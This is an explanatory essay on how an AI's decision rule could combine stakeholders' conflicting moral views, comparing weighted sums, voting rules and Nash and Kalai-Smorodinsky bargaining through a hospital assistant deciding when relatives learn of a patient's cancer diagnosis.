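# Combining stakeholders' moral views into an AI's decision rule: bargaining, voting and moral parliaments

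## What does it mean to combine several moral views into one decision rule?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people will often serve people who disagree about right and wrong. It can act in only one way at a time, so someone, usually its designer, has to choose a procedure that turns these people's moral views into one course of action. Voting theorists have compared such procedures since the eighteenth century, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, grew out of that work. Bargaining theory covers cases in which people can gain by making a deal. More recently, philosophers have applied the same mathematics to a single person who cannot decide which moral theory is true.

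How much an AI needs to combine moral views depends on whom its actions affect. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) accept that a personal assistant that can affect only its user may simply follow that user's preferences, but hold that a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. For intermediate cases, such as an AI acting for a company or a democratic body, they call it natural to aggregate the stakeholders' preferences. Developers can't avoid choosing how to combine views by ignoring the question. They commonly train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the judges truly disagree, fitting one scoring function to their answers already settles the disagreement in some particular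 way.

### The hospital assistant

A hospital uses an AI assistant to keep patients' relatives informed. A scan shows that a patient has advanced cancer. The patient is asleep and doesn't know yet, but the patient's children have asked to hear any news immediately. The assistant can write to them now or wait.

Hospitals are close to facing this. In *Healthcare Professionals' Interactions with Families of Hospitalized Patients Through Information Technologies*, Lopez-Luna, Machucho and colleagues (2025) asked 51 staff at a Mexican children's hospital about software that would message families automatically, as a first step towards introducing AI. The staff were wary, and 39% were interested in such messages "only sometimes".

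The moral disagreement is also real. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients and their relatives, clinicians, and members of the public in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, for *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*. Of the patients and relatives, 43% agreed that a physician should withhold information from a patient when a family member requests it, compared with 28% of the public and 11% of clinicians. About 58% of the patients and relatives thought the patient should hear bad news first, while about 41% named a spouse or close relative. In China, the family often does hear first. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, based on interviews with 41 family members, describes relatives who decide together, negotiate with the doctors and then break the news themselves. In a survey from Türkiye, *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives' Point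 of View*, 83% of relatives said that if they were the patient, they would want their companion to know they might be dying.

Suppose the hospital finds two groups with different views. One believes that a family faces illness together and should hear any news at once, while the other believes that news about a patient belongs to the patient first. The assistant could follow one of three policies.

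| Option | What the assistant does | Party 1 (family at once) | Party 2 (patient first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sends the relatives the result as soon as it arrives | 1 | 0 |
| B | Tells the relatives at once that a result is in and asks them to come; the doctor tells the patient first, that same day, and brings the relatives in if the patient agrees | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | Sends nothing until the patient has heard the result and agreed to share it | 0 | 1 |

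The numbers come from Example 4 in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), which has two extreme options and a third that each side rates nearly as highly as its favorite. The original example has no story, and the hospital is one way to interpret it.

Each camp is a *party*, which is anyone or anything given a say in the decision. A party can be a group of stakeholders who share a view, or a moral theory representing such a view. A theory has no wishes, so in that case "party 1 prefers A" means only that A comes out better on theory 1. A party's *weight* is its share of the say, from 0 to 1, and all the weights add up to 1. With two parties, party 1 has weight *p* and party 2 has weight 1 − *p*. If the hospital based its weights on the Jeddah patients' and relatives' answers about who should hear first, *p* would be about 0.4. If it used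 the clinicians' answers, *p* would be 0.35.

An *option* is something the AI could do, and a *lottery* picks an option at random with fixed probabilities, such as by tossing a coin to choose between A and C. The numbers in the table are *scores*, which show how good each option is by a party's own standards. An *aggregation rule* uses the weights and the parties' scores or rankings to select the option or lottery that the AI follows. Philosophers usually write "credence" for weight, and "utility" or "choiceworthiness" for score.

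### Rankings, scores and the missing common unit

A *ranking* gives only the order of the options, such as party 1 putting A above B and B above C. Scores also give the size of the gaps between options. Some moral views may give only a ranking. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, offer Kant's ethics as a plausible example. They say that it ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is larger.

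Where gaps between scores do make sense, lotteries define what they mean. Party 1's score of 0.7 for B means that it considers B for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If it considered a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C as good as B, its score for B would be 0.4. This construction goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it works only for a party whose attitude to risk satisfies the consistency axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues warn that moral theories built to fit common-sense intuition may violate these axioms. For a party that satisfies them, a lottery's score is the average of its options' scores, weighted by probability, so the coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each party.

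This fixes only how one gap compares with another inside a single party's view. The zero and the unit remain free, as they do with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Party 1's scores for C, B and A could be 0, 0.7 and 1, or 20, 90 and 120, and they would describe the same moral view. This causes no problem until someone adds one party's scores to another's. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where the second gets undue influence on the sum because its unit is smaller. The same thing can happen in the hospital example. If *p* is 0.9, the scores in the table give A the highest weighted total, at 0.9 against 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. If party 2's scores for A, B and C are instead written as 0, 7 and 10, B wins with 1.33, ahead of C with 1 and A with 0.9, even though nobody's moral view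 has changed.

Asking which party has more at stake does not reliably give the true exchange rate, because the question can lack an intuitive answer. MacAskill and colleagues find none in the case of killing one person to save fifty. A theory of rights forbids the killing, while utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, requires it. Economists face the same difficulty when comparing people and call it the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. The table's scale from 0 to 1 is therefore a convention, which gives each party's worst option 0 and its best option 1. The two scores of 0.7 do not mean that both camps would be equally content with B.

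A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that is better for at least one party and worse for none. Identifying one doesn't require a common unit for comparing the parties' gains and losses. Switching from the coin toss to B is a Pareto improvement because both parties rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but switching from A to B is not, because party 1 drops from 1 to 0.7. No switch among A, B and C is a Pareto improvement. This test therefore rules out the coin toss, but the hospital still needs an aggregation rule to choose among the other three options.

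### One unsure mind, or many people who disagree

The same table fits two different situations. In the first, which philosophers call moral uncertainty, an ethicist who writes the assistant's policy is unsure which of two moral theories is true, and *p* is the ethicist's degree of belief in theory 1. In the second, forty of a hundred stakeholders are sure of theory 1, the other sixty are sure of theory 2, and *p* is the share of stakeholders who hold theory 1. Work on moral uncertainty concerns competing views held by a single agent, as *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes, and does not directly address how to respond to other people's confidence in a public dispute.

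Combining the moral views of many people is formally similar to combining the moral theories that one person is unsure about, and researchers have applied ideas from each problem to the other. MacAskill and colleagues treat moral theories as voters and use results from voting theory. AI researchers have in turn applied these results to groups of people. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) treat the proportion of people who endorse a theory as the credence in that theory, though they add in a footnote that the number may also represent one person's confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman let the weights come from either the system designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, and the algorithm is the same either way.

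A theorem about the arithmetic holds whatever *p* measures, but the reasons for preferring one rule to another have to be argued afresh each time they are applied to many people instead of one mind.

Whether a designer should change a theory's weight depends on what the weight means. If *p* is a probability, a good argument against theory 1 is a reason to lower it, but if *p* is the share of stakeholders who hold theory 1, lowering it because of that argument takes away some of their say. This problem arises in Szabo and Modgil's example of a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. They reduce the weight of utilitarianism for the insulin option because the robot has too little time and computing power to forecast the consequences well, and they would let the rule-based view prevail even if most people favoured utilitarianism.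 That is sensible as a judgement about which method is reliable in the moment, but discounting a majority's votes this way needs a defence, perhaps that those voters would themselves want a bad forecast discounted.

The two readings are linked. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats uncertainty about norms as the rational response to disagreement among reasonable people. But if 40% of people hold a view, it does not follow that the view is 40% likely to be true. A head count can also misstate how much say each person is entitled to. The Jeddah researchers recruited their public respondents in shopping malls. A shopper's opinion may be as good evidence of what is right as a patient's, but the patient has a claim over news of their own illness that the shopper lacks.

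A bargain between people gets much of its authority from their consent, which moral theories cannot give. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical", and they find no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. With stakeholders there often is such a fact, since the nurses may stop using the assistant or the hospital may go back to telephone calls. But if a designer only calculates the bargain that the two camps would have struck, the camps still haven't agreed to it. An ethicist wrongs nobody by overruling their own doubts, but a hospital that overrules party 2 owes that party's members some justification. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, compare theories of what an unsure individual should do with public reason liberalism, on which the state may act only if it can justify the action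 to all reasonable people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* raises a similar worry about AI, that the norms built into a system may give some people illegitimate authority over others.

People can also lie about how they rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues don't count resistance to dishonest voting in a method's favour, because an agent who knows a moral theory knows how it ranks the options. The method they favour, the Borda rule, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, subtracts one for every option ranked above it, and multiplies the result by the party's weight. Suppose *p* is 0.45 and everyone is honest. C wins with 0.2, against 0 for B and −0.2 for A. If party 1 now pretends that its order is B, A, C, then B wins with 0.9, and party 1 gets an outcome it scores at 0.7 instead of its worst. Party 2 can retaliate by pretending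 that B is its own worst option, and C wins again. A rule used with a survey of real stakeholders therefore also has to secure honest answers.

### Sums, votes and bargains

The candidate rules fall into three families:

- A sum multiplies each party's score for an option by the party's weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.
- A vote gives each party votes in proportion to its weight and picks the winner from the parties' choices or rankings, usually without regard to the size of the gaps.
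- A bargain starts from what each party would get without a deal and selects an option by how much the parties gain over that.

Bargaining, voting and moral parliaments overlap. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a moral parliament as an imagined assembly whose delegates negotiate and then vote. Each party has delegates in proportion to its weight.

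These rules can differ sharply in how they respond to a small change in opinion. Suppose the hospital's survey put *p* at 0.49 last year and puts it at 0.51 this year. If the assistant follows whichever party is larger, it switches from C to A, so relatives who last year would have heard nothing until the patient agreed now get the diagnosis before the patient does. If it instead draws lots and follows party 1 with probability *p*, the chance of A rises from 49% to 51%, and hardly anyone would notice. The two-point shift may not even reflect a change of opinion, because a survey of about 200 people, as in the Jeddah group of patients and relatives, has a sampling error of some seven points either way, even if the sample is random. The hospital has to decide how much such a small difference should be able to change what the assistant does, and what it would give up by choosing a rule that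 changes the assistant's behavior gradually.

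## Why not add up the scores, or follow the largest group?

The hospital could settle its disagreement with one line of arithmetic, the *weighted sum*:

S(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

Here x is an option, pᵢ is the weight of party i, and uᵢ(x) is the score party i gives x. The AI takes the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness". If party 1, which wants the family to hear at once, has a weight of 0.6, then A gets 0.6, B gets 0.7 and C gets 0.4. The assistant chooses B, so it tells the relatives that a result is in, and the doctor speaks to the patient first.

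The *favourite-theory rule* follows the party with the largest weight. That is party 1, so the assistant chooses A and sends the relatives the diagnosis. The *favourite-option rule* chooses the option most likely to be permissible, measured by the total weight of the parties that permit it. If each party permits only its own best option, A wins again, with 0.6 against 0.4 for C and 0 for B. When the parties are people, this amounts to an ordinary vote in which the most popular first choice wins.

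The favourite-theory and favourite-option rules can give different answers when several parties recommend the same act for different reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of such rules, describes a hungry village that could clear a forest for grazing, which would destroy the last habitat of an endangered monkey. On one view, with weight 0.4, justice guarantees every individual a minimum, whatever its species, so the forest should be kept. Two other views, with weight 0.3 each, favour clearing it, one to maximise total welfare and the other because humans come first. The favourite-theory rule keeps the forest because the first view has the most weight, while the favourite-option rule clears it because the other two views have a combined weight of 0.6.

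### Trouble with following the largest party

The result of the favourite-theory rule depends on how someone has sorted the views into parties. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to ethical egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves. The person divides the 90% equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, giving each 9%. If each variety counts as a separate party, egoism has the largest weight, so the rule can require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong.

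The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose the family-first group, which has a weight of 0.6, splits into two groups of 0.3 that disagree about whether to phone or write. The patient-first group is now the largest, so the assistant switches from A to C, although nobody has changed their mind about who should hear first. Whoever draws up the survey's categories could therefore decide the outcome. The weighted sum and the favourite-option rule avoid this because both family-first groups still support A, with a combined weight of 0.6.

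Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the favourite-theory rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. *Moral Uncertainty* responds with a case about prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A person is 98% sure of this view but unsure how much more such benefits matter, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions. Because the versions disagree in a few rare situations, the proposal counts them separately, and the rule follows utilitarianism, which has 2%. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that anyone who finds this absurd has two possible grounds. One is that the versions belong together, in which case there is a proper way to group theories after all. The other is that people should do whatever is most probably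 right, which is the favourite-option rule and has its own problems. The first part of this reply assumes that a grouping principle exists but doesn't state it.

Both favourite rules also ignore stakes. Suppose party 1, with a weight of 0.6, scores option X at 5 and option Y at 4, while party 2, with a weight of 0.4, scores them at 1 and 4. X wins under the favourite rules, but Y wins under the weighted sum, by 4 to 3.4, because party 2 stands to lose three points and party 1 only one. Gustafsson points out that this objection compares the size of gaps across parties, and a defender of either rule can deny that such comparisons make sense.

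Gustafsson has since rejected the favourite-theory rule, using an argument that needs no common unit for comparing scores across theories. In the example, a person is evenly split between two theories and expects a new argument to shift the balance to 60–40 in favour of one of them. The person will then choose between a steady option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, which scores 5 on the theory then ahead and 1 on the other. The favourite-theory rule always picks the partisan option. If theory 1 is true, the new argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so by theory 1's standards this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for always choosing the steady option. The same holds for theory 2, so the rule leads to a plan that is worse by both theories' standards.

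The loss is clearer when two camps of people take turns being the majority. Each camp gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3, when both could have had 4 all the time.

### The case for adding

For one person who is unsure which moral view is right, the best argument for adding up the scores is that people already reason this way about facts. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She believes it is wrong to eat a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens count as persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities make something a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, she might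 have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

Moral claims can be assigned probabilities even though their truth is not a matter of chance. The digits of π are not a matter of chance either, but it makes sense for someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit to pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

This argument does not carry over directly to a group. An ethicist who is unsure between two theories can use the sum to estimate how good an act is. But if 60 people hold one view and 40 hold another, there may be no single quantity to estimate, and a decision against either view is a loss for the people who hold it.

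In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that does apply to groups. Its first premise is that the AI, like the parties, scores a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its options' scores. Its second premise, a Pareto condition, is that the AI is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every party is. Harsanyi proved that the AI's scores must then be a weighted sum of the parties' scores, plus a constant.

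The hospital example shows how little room these assumptions leave. Add an option N, in which the result gets lost and nobody hears anything, and suppose both parties score it 0. Suppose too that the AI scores A at 0.6, C at 0.4 and N at 0. Its score for B now follows:

1. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each party, and 0.5 to the AI.
2. A lottery with a 5/7 chance of B and a 2/7 chance of N is also worth 0.5 to each party, since 5/7 of 0.7 is 0.5.
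3. Both parties are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the AI must be too.
4. Five-sevenths of the AI's score for B must therefore equal 0.5, which makes that score 0.7.

The weighted sum gives exactly this. A stronger Pareto condition rules out negative weights by requiring the AI to rank one option at least as high as another whenever every party does.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. In the example, they came from the AI's scores for A and C. An AI that adopted party 1's scores would also satisfy the conditions so far, with weights of 1 and 0. To exclude that, one must add the condition that any change which is better for some party and worse for none counts as an improvement.

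*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that the result still holds approximately when a system violates the Pareto condition slightly. If the AI's score for x is never more than ε below its score for y when every party finds x at least as good as y, then there is one weighted sum that is within ε/2 of the AI's score for every option. For example, if the AI's scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, they differ from that sum by at most 0.05. The guarantee is uninformative once ε is as large as the AI's whole scale.

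Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition and keeps the assumption that the AI scores a lottery at the average score of its options, weighted by their probabilities. Bargaining rules drop that assumption. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution, the best-known bargaining rule, can rank a lottery above every option in it.

### Putting the parties on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem also does not supply the common unit that the sum needs. As Nascimento notes, rescaling the parties' scores makes no difference to the result, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate. If party 2's scores become ten times larger, its weight drops from 0.4 to 0.04 and the AI behaves as before. But if a hospital has fixed the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 based on a survey, the unit matters.

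Finding a judgement that two theories share does not always give their scores a common unit. Utilitarians and prioritarians both think that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. *Moral Uncertainty* considers a drug that would give two people nine more years each, and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving one is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. If both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about half a unit to the prioritarian. The exchange rate between the two theories' units nearly doubles from the first case to the second.

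*Normalisation* sets the exchange rate by convention instead of trying to find the true one. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, so that all parties' best options count equally, as do all their worst options. The hospital's scale from 0 to 1 does this. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a party's scores from their mean. Suppose one party scores four options 1, 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their ranges are equal, but the first party's scores are more spread out. Equalising the variance shrinks the first party's scores relative to the second's, so that the second party's gap between best and worst becomes about 1.4 times the first's.

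The choice of how to put moral theories on a common scale can make a large difference. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% in an absolutist view that sorts acts into forbidden and allowed, and forbids lying. If the two scales have equal ranges across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The person then may not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their own family. Equalising the variance instead reduces the absolutist view's influence.

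They also give two arguments for equalising variance. First, a party that scores every option the same has no influence, and the standard deviation of a party's scores, the square root of their variance, measures how far they are from being all the same. Second, when nothing is known about the other parties' views, only equal variance gives every party the same gain, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its weight. Ecoffet and Lehman have since built variance normalisation into artificial agents.

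Normalisation is easier to defend for people than for theories. As *Moral Uncertainty* puts it, "one can be unfair to a person", but not to a theory, and stakeholders can reasonably demand an equal say. But a camp that hardly cares about a decision then gets as much influence as one for which it is grave. When there are only two options, normalising by either method makes every party's gap between them the same size, so the larger side always wins. Gustafsson shows that his argument about future changes of mind therefore counts against variance normalisation too.

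### When a party can only rank

Some parties rank the options but have no scores to normalise. For these, MacAskill proposes the Borda rule, or Borda count, which adds and subtracts points according to an option's place in each party's ranking. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons in effect applies much the same rule.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the appeal of the Borda count with a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens a deadly riot unless the verdict is guilty. The judge can convict, order a retrial or acquit. A utilitarian view with weight 0.35 ranks the options in that order. Common-sense morality, at 0.34, prefers a retrial, then acquittal, then conviction. A duty-based view, at 0.31, prefers acquittal, then a retrial, then conviction. Both favourite rules select conviction, although nearly two-thirds of the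 weight lies with views that rank it last. The Borda count selects a retrial, which scores 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.6 for conviction.

In the hospital example, though, the Borda count scores A at 0.4, B at 0 and C at −0.4, so it chooses A. These scores cannot reflect that both camps find B nearly as good as their favourite.

Voting theorists often prefer Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because a theory can get a worse result when its weight increases, which never happens under the Borda count. In one of their cases, a theory's weight rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and the winner changes from that theory's second choice to its third. In an election, some voters would similarly get a better result by not voting.

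Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, supports the voting approach but objects to the Borda count. The Borda count makes each step in a ranking worth one point, so it treats a ranking as if it were a set of scores. Its result can also change when one option is counted as two. MacAskill would prevent this by giving each option a size, so that two halves count as one whole, but Tarsney doubts there is a natural way to measure these sizes. Tarsney's alternative is a Condorcet method called the uncovered set, which drops an option only if some rival beats it and does at least as well as it does against every other option. This method needs no points, but it can leave more than one option. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three remain.

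Some parties may score the options while others only rank them. Tarsney (2020), in *Vive la différence?*, argues that moral theories vary in structure even more widely than that, which is a challenge for any single rule. Trying to solve this by combining similar theories first and then merging the results can go wrong. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which such a procedure picks a theory's worst option when that theory has a weight of 2/9, and its favourite when it has no weight.

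### Fanaticism

The sum can also be too sensitive to stakes. Suppose party 1 has a weight of 0.6, party 2 has 0.39, and a third party has the remaining 0.01. The third party regards telling the relatives anything before the patient knows as a monstrous betrayal, and scores A and B at −100 and C at 0. The totals are now −0.4 for A, about −0.31 for B and 0.39 for C. A party with one per cent of the weight has moved the assistant from B to C, which philosophers call *fanaticism*.

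Adding up the scores doesn't work if they can be infinite. Someone who can save ten lives by lying, and who gives 1% to the view that lying is infinitely wrong, gets a total of minus infinity for the lie. But the same person should presumably also give some weight to the view that letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then total minus infinity, so the sum can't rank them. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the fanatical verdict or giving such theories no weight, or next to none. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions, the second because a credence of zero means that no evidence could change one's mind.

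Their main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality. A tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem for ordinary expected utility theory, and they expect one solution to work for both. They add that absolutist theories may only rank acts, in which case the Borda count would limit their influence.

Normalising each party's scores to a scale from 0 to 1 also helps. The third party in the hospital then scores C at 1 and the other options at 0, and B wins again with about 0.69. But normalisation treats every extreme score as an exaggeration. If the third party were patients whose relatives might harm them, there would be good reason to count their −100 in full.

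Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a fault. They describe someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing, but who devotes nearly all their time and money to insects because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. This seems wrong, but they cite an argument that any rule which avoids such conclusions will be too timid, meaning that even a vast increase in a possible benefit won't make up for a tiny drop in its probability. They tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum to bargaining. They think the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining instead is that the Nash solution is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism.

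## How does Nash bargaining pick a compromise?

A weighted sum needs a common unit for the parties' scores, and a party with enormous scores can dominate the result. Bargaining rules instead start from how much each party would gain compared with having no deal.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known of these rules. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) illustrates it with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Each assigns a value to every item, and if they can't agree, both keep what they have. Nash's solution is the swap with the highest product of gains. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximized the sum of the gains would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4,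 which have a larger sum (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56).

When the parties have unequal weights, each gain is raised to the power of the party's weight:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here dᵢ is party i's score if there is no agreement, and these scores together make up the *disagreement point*. The *Nash solution* is the option or lottery with the highest N among those that leave no party below its disagreement score.

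### The hospital's bargain

Suppose each camp in the hospital expects the outcome it likes least if there is no deal. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), though other choices are possible. Option A, which sends the relatives the diagnosis at once, gives party 2 no gain. Option C, which keeps the relatives waiting for the patient's consent, gives party 1 no gain. The product of the two parties' gains is therefore 0 for both options, while for option B, the compromise, it is 0.7. If the assistant has to pick one option without randomizing, B wins at every weight between 0 and 1, even if party 2 has only 1% of the say.

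Lotteries make the result less lopsided. Suppose the assistant follows A with probability q and B otherwise. Party 1 then gets 0.7 + 0.3q on average, and party 2 gets 0.7(1 − q). The best q also maximises the logarithm of the product:

p log(0.7 + 0.3q) + (1 − p) log(0.7(1 − q))

At the maximum, a slightly higher q helps party 1 exactly as much as it hurts party 2, once the weights are counted:

0.3p / (0.7 + 0.3q) = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

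Solving this gives q = (p − 0.7)/0.3. If p is 0.7 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so A gets no chance. The table is symmetric between the two parties, so C has a chance only when p is below 0.3, with probability (0.3 − p)/0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.7 the Nash solution is B for certain, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report for this example.

At p = 0.8, the formula gives a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. Party 1 then averages 0.8 and party 2 about 0.47, for a weighted product of 0.718. This is higher than the 0.700 from choosing B for certain or the 0.712 from an even chance of A and B. Maximizing the weighted sum would instead lead to choosing A for certain, since its sum is 0.8 and B's is 0.7.

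If B is not available, the assistant can only mix A and C. A lottery that picks A with probability q has the product q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), which is highest when q = p. If p is 0.6, the relatives have a 60% chance of getting the diagnosis at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two parties rank two options in opposite orders, and disagreement leaves each party with the score of its worse option, each party gets its favourite with a probability equal to its weight. The result is the same as if the assistant had drawn one party at random, in proportion to the weights, and obeyed it.

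### Where the product comes from

Nash derived the product from four conditions that a fair bargain should meet. Kıbrıs (2008) gives their modern form in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

- **Pareto optimality.** The rule never picks an outcome that allows a Pareto improvement, such as the coin toss between A and C when B is available. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition of individual rationality, on which each party must gain from the deal, can take its place without changing the result.
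- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same after the parties trade places, they must gain equally. This excludes letting one party dictate.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of a party's scores must not change what happens. This excludes adding up raw scores.
- **Contraction independence.** If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it must still be chosen. Nash's reason is that two people who agree that B is fair should also be willing to agree not to look at certain other deals.

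At equal weights, the Pareto and symmetry conditions settle the hospital's case, because B is the only efficient outcome that treats both camps alike. For less symmetric cases, Nash's proof also uses the other two conditions. We can choose units so that the outcome with the highest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available pair of gains can then total more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a pair into the product-maximising outcome would raise the product above 1. We can therefore enclose the available outcomes in a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only outcome that satisfies Pareto optimality and symmetry. By contraction independence, (1, 1) must still be chosen when the set shrinks back to the available outcomes.

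Dropping the symmetry condition gives the weighted version of the rule. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power.

The Nash solution needs no common unit because it is scale invariant. In an earlier example with p at 0.9, rewriting party 2's scores from 0, 0.7 and 1 to 0, 7 and 10 switched the weighted sum's choice from A to B. Under the Nash rule, the same change multiplies every product by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. This keeps the products in the same order, so the assistant still follows A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. Adding a constant to all of a party's scores has no effect either, because subtracting the disagreement score cancels it.

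Nash bargaining also avoids the favourite-theory rule's problem with sorting views into parties. Two groups with identical scores and weights of 0.3 each count exactly as much as one group with a weight of 0.6, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

### Equal fractions and equal gains

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a party's best available option sets its level of aspiration, so removing that option could reasonably change the bargain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and makes that fraction as high as possible. The *egalitarian* rule gives every party the same gain, measured in raw units, and makes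 that gain as large as possible.

Kıbrıs compares the three rules on a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's score is 1 − t, the country's is √t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The last column of the table shows what happens if the Union's scores are measured in a unit half as large, which doubles them.

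| Rule | Tariff | Union's score | Country's score | Tariff after the Union's numbers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Using the egalitarian rule requires knowing how the parties' units compare, which is the problem bargaining was supposed to avoid.

The square root in the country's score makes the country cautious, so it would take a middling tariff over a gamble with the same average. If its score were simply t, all three rules would set the tariff at 0.5, so under each of them it gets a lower tariff because of its caution. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, presents the same case as dividing a pie, where the cautious eater gets a third under the Nash rule and about 38% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

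This gives people a reason to hide their caution. Suppose the hospital's camps have equal weights, and party 1 pretends to be bolder than it is by reporting 0.4 for B, the compromise, instead of 0.7. The Nash solution moves from B for certain to a lottery with about an 83% chance of B and a 17% chance of A. By party 1's real scores, the lottery is worth 0.75, so party 1 does better than the 0.7 it would have got by reporting truthfully.

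The Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules also react differently to changes in the available options. Suppose the hospital's lawyers forbid A, while the disagreement point and the equal weights stay the same. The Nash solution is still B. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the most party 1 could get is now 0.7, so the rule gives it less, and the solution changes from B to a lottery with a 77% chance of B and a 23% chance of C. That seems hard on party 1, which has to concede more because it lost its favourite option.

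But the Nash rule can also leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose A is available again and someone proposes a policy D that scores 1 for party 1 and 0.6 for party 2. For any score party 1 gets, party 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves from B to D, and party 2 drops from 0.7 to 0.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms forbid this, and their rule mixes D with C so that both parties get about 0.71. How bad the drop is depends on whether one minds party 2 losing 0.1 so that party 1 can gain 0.3. The weighted sum, with the scores as given, would also choose D.

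The basic Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules don't use weights, so both choose B from the original three options regardless of the hospital's survey results. There are also weighted versions of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

### Aversion to moral risk

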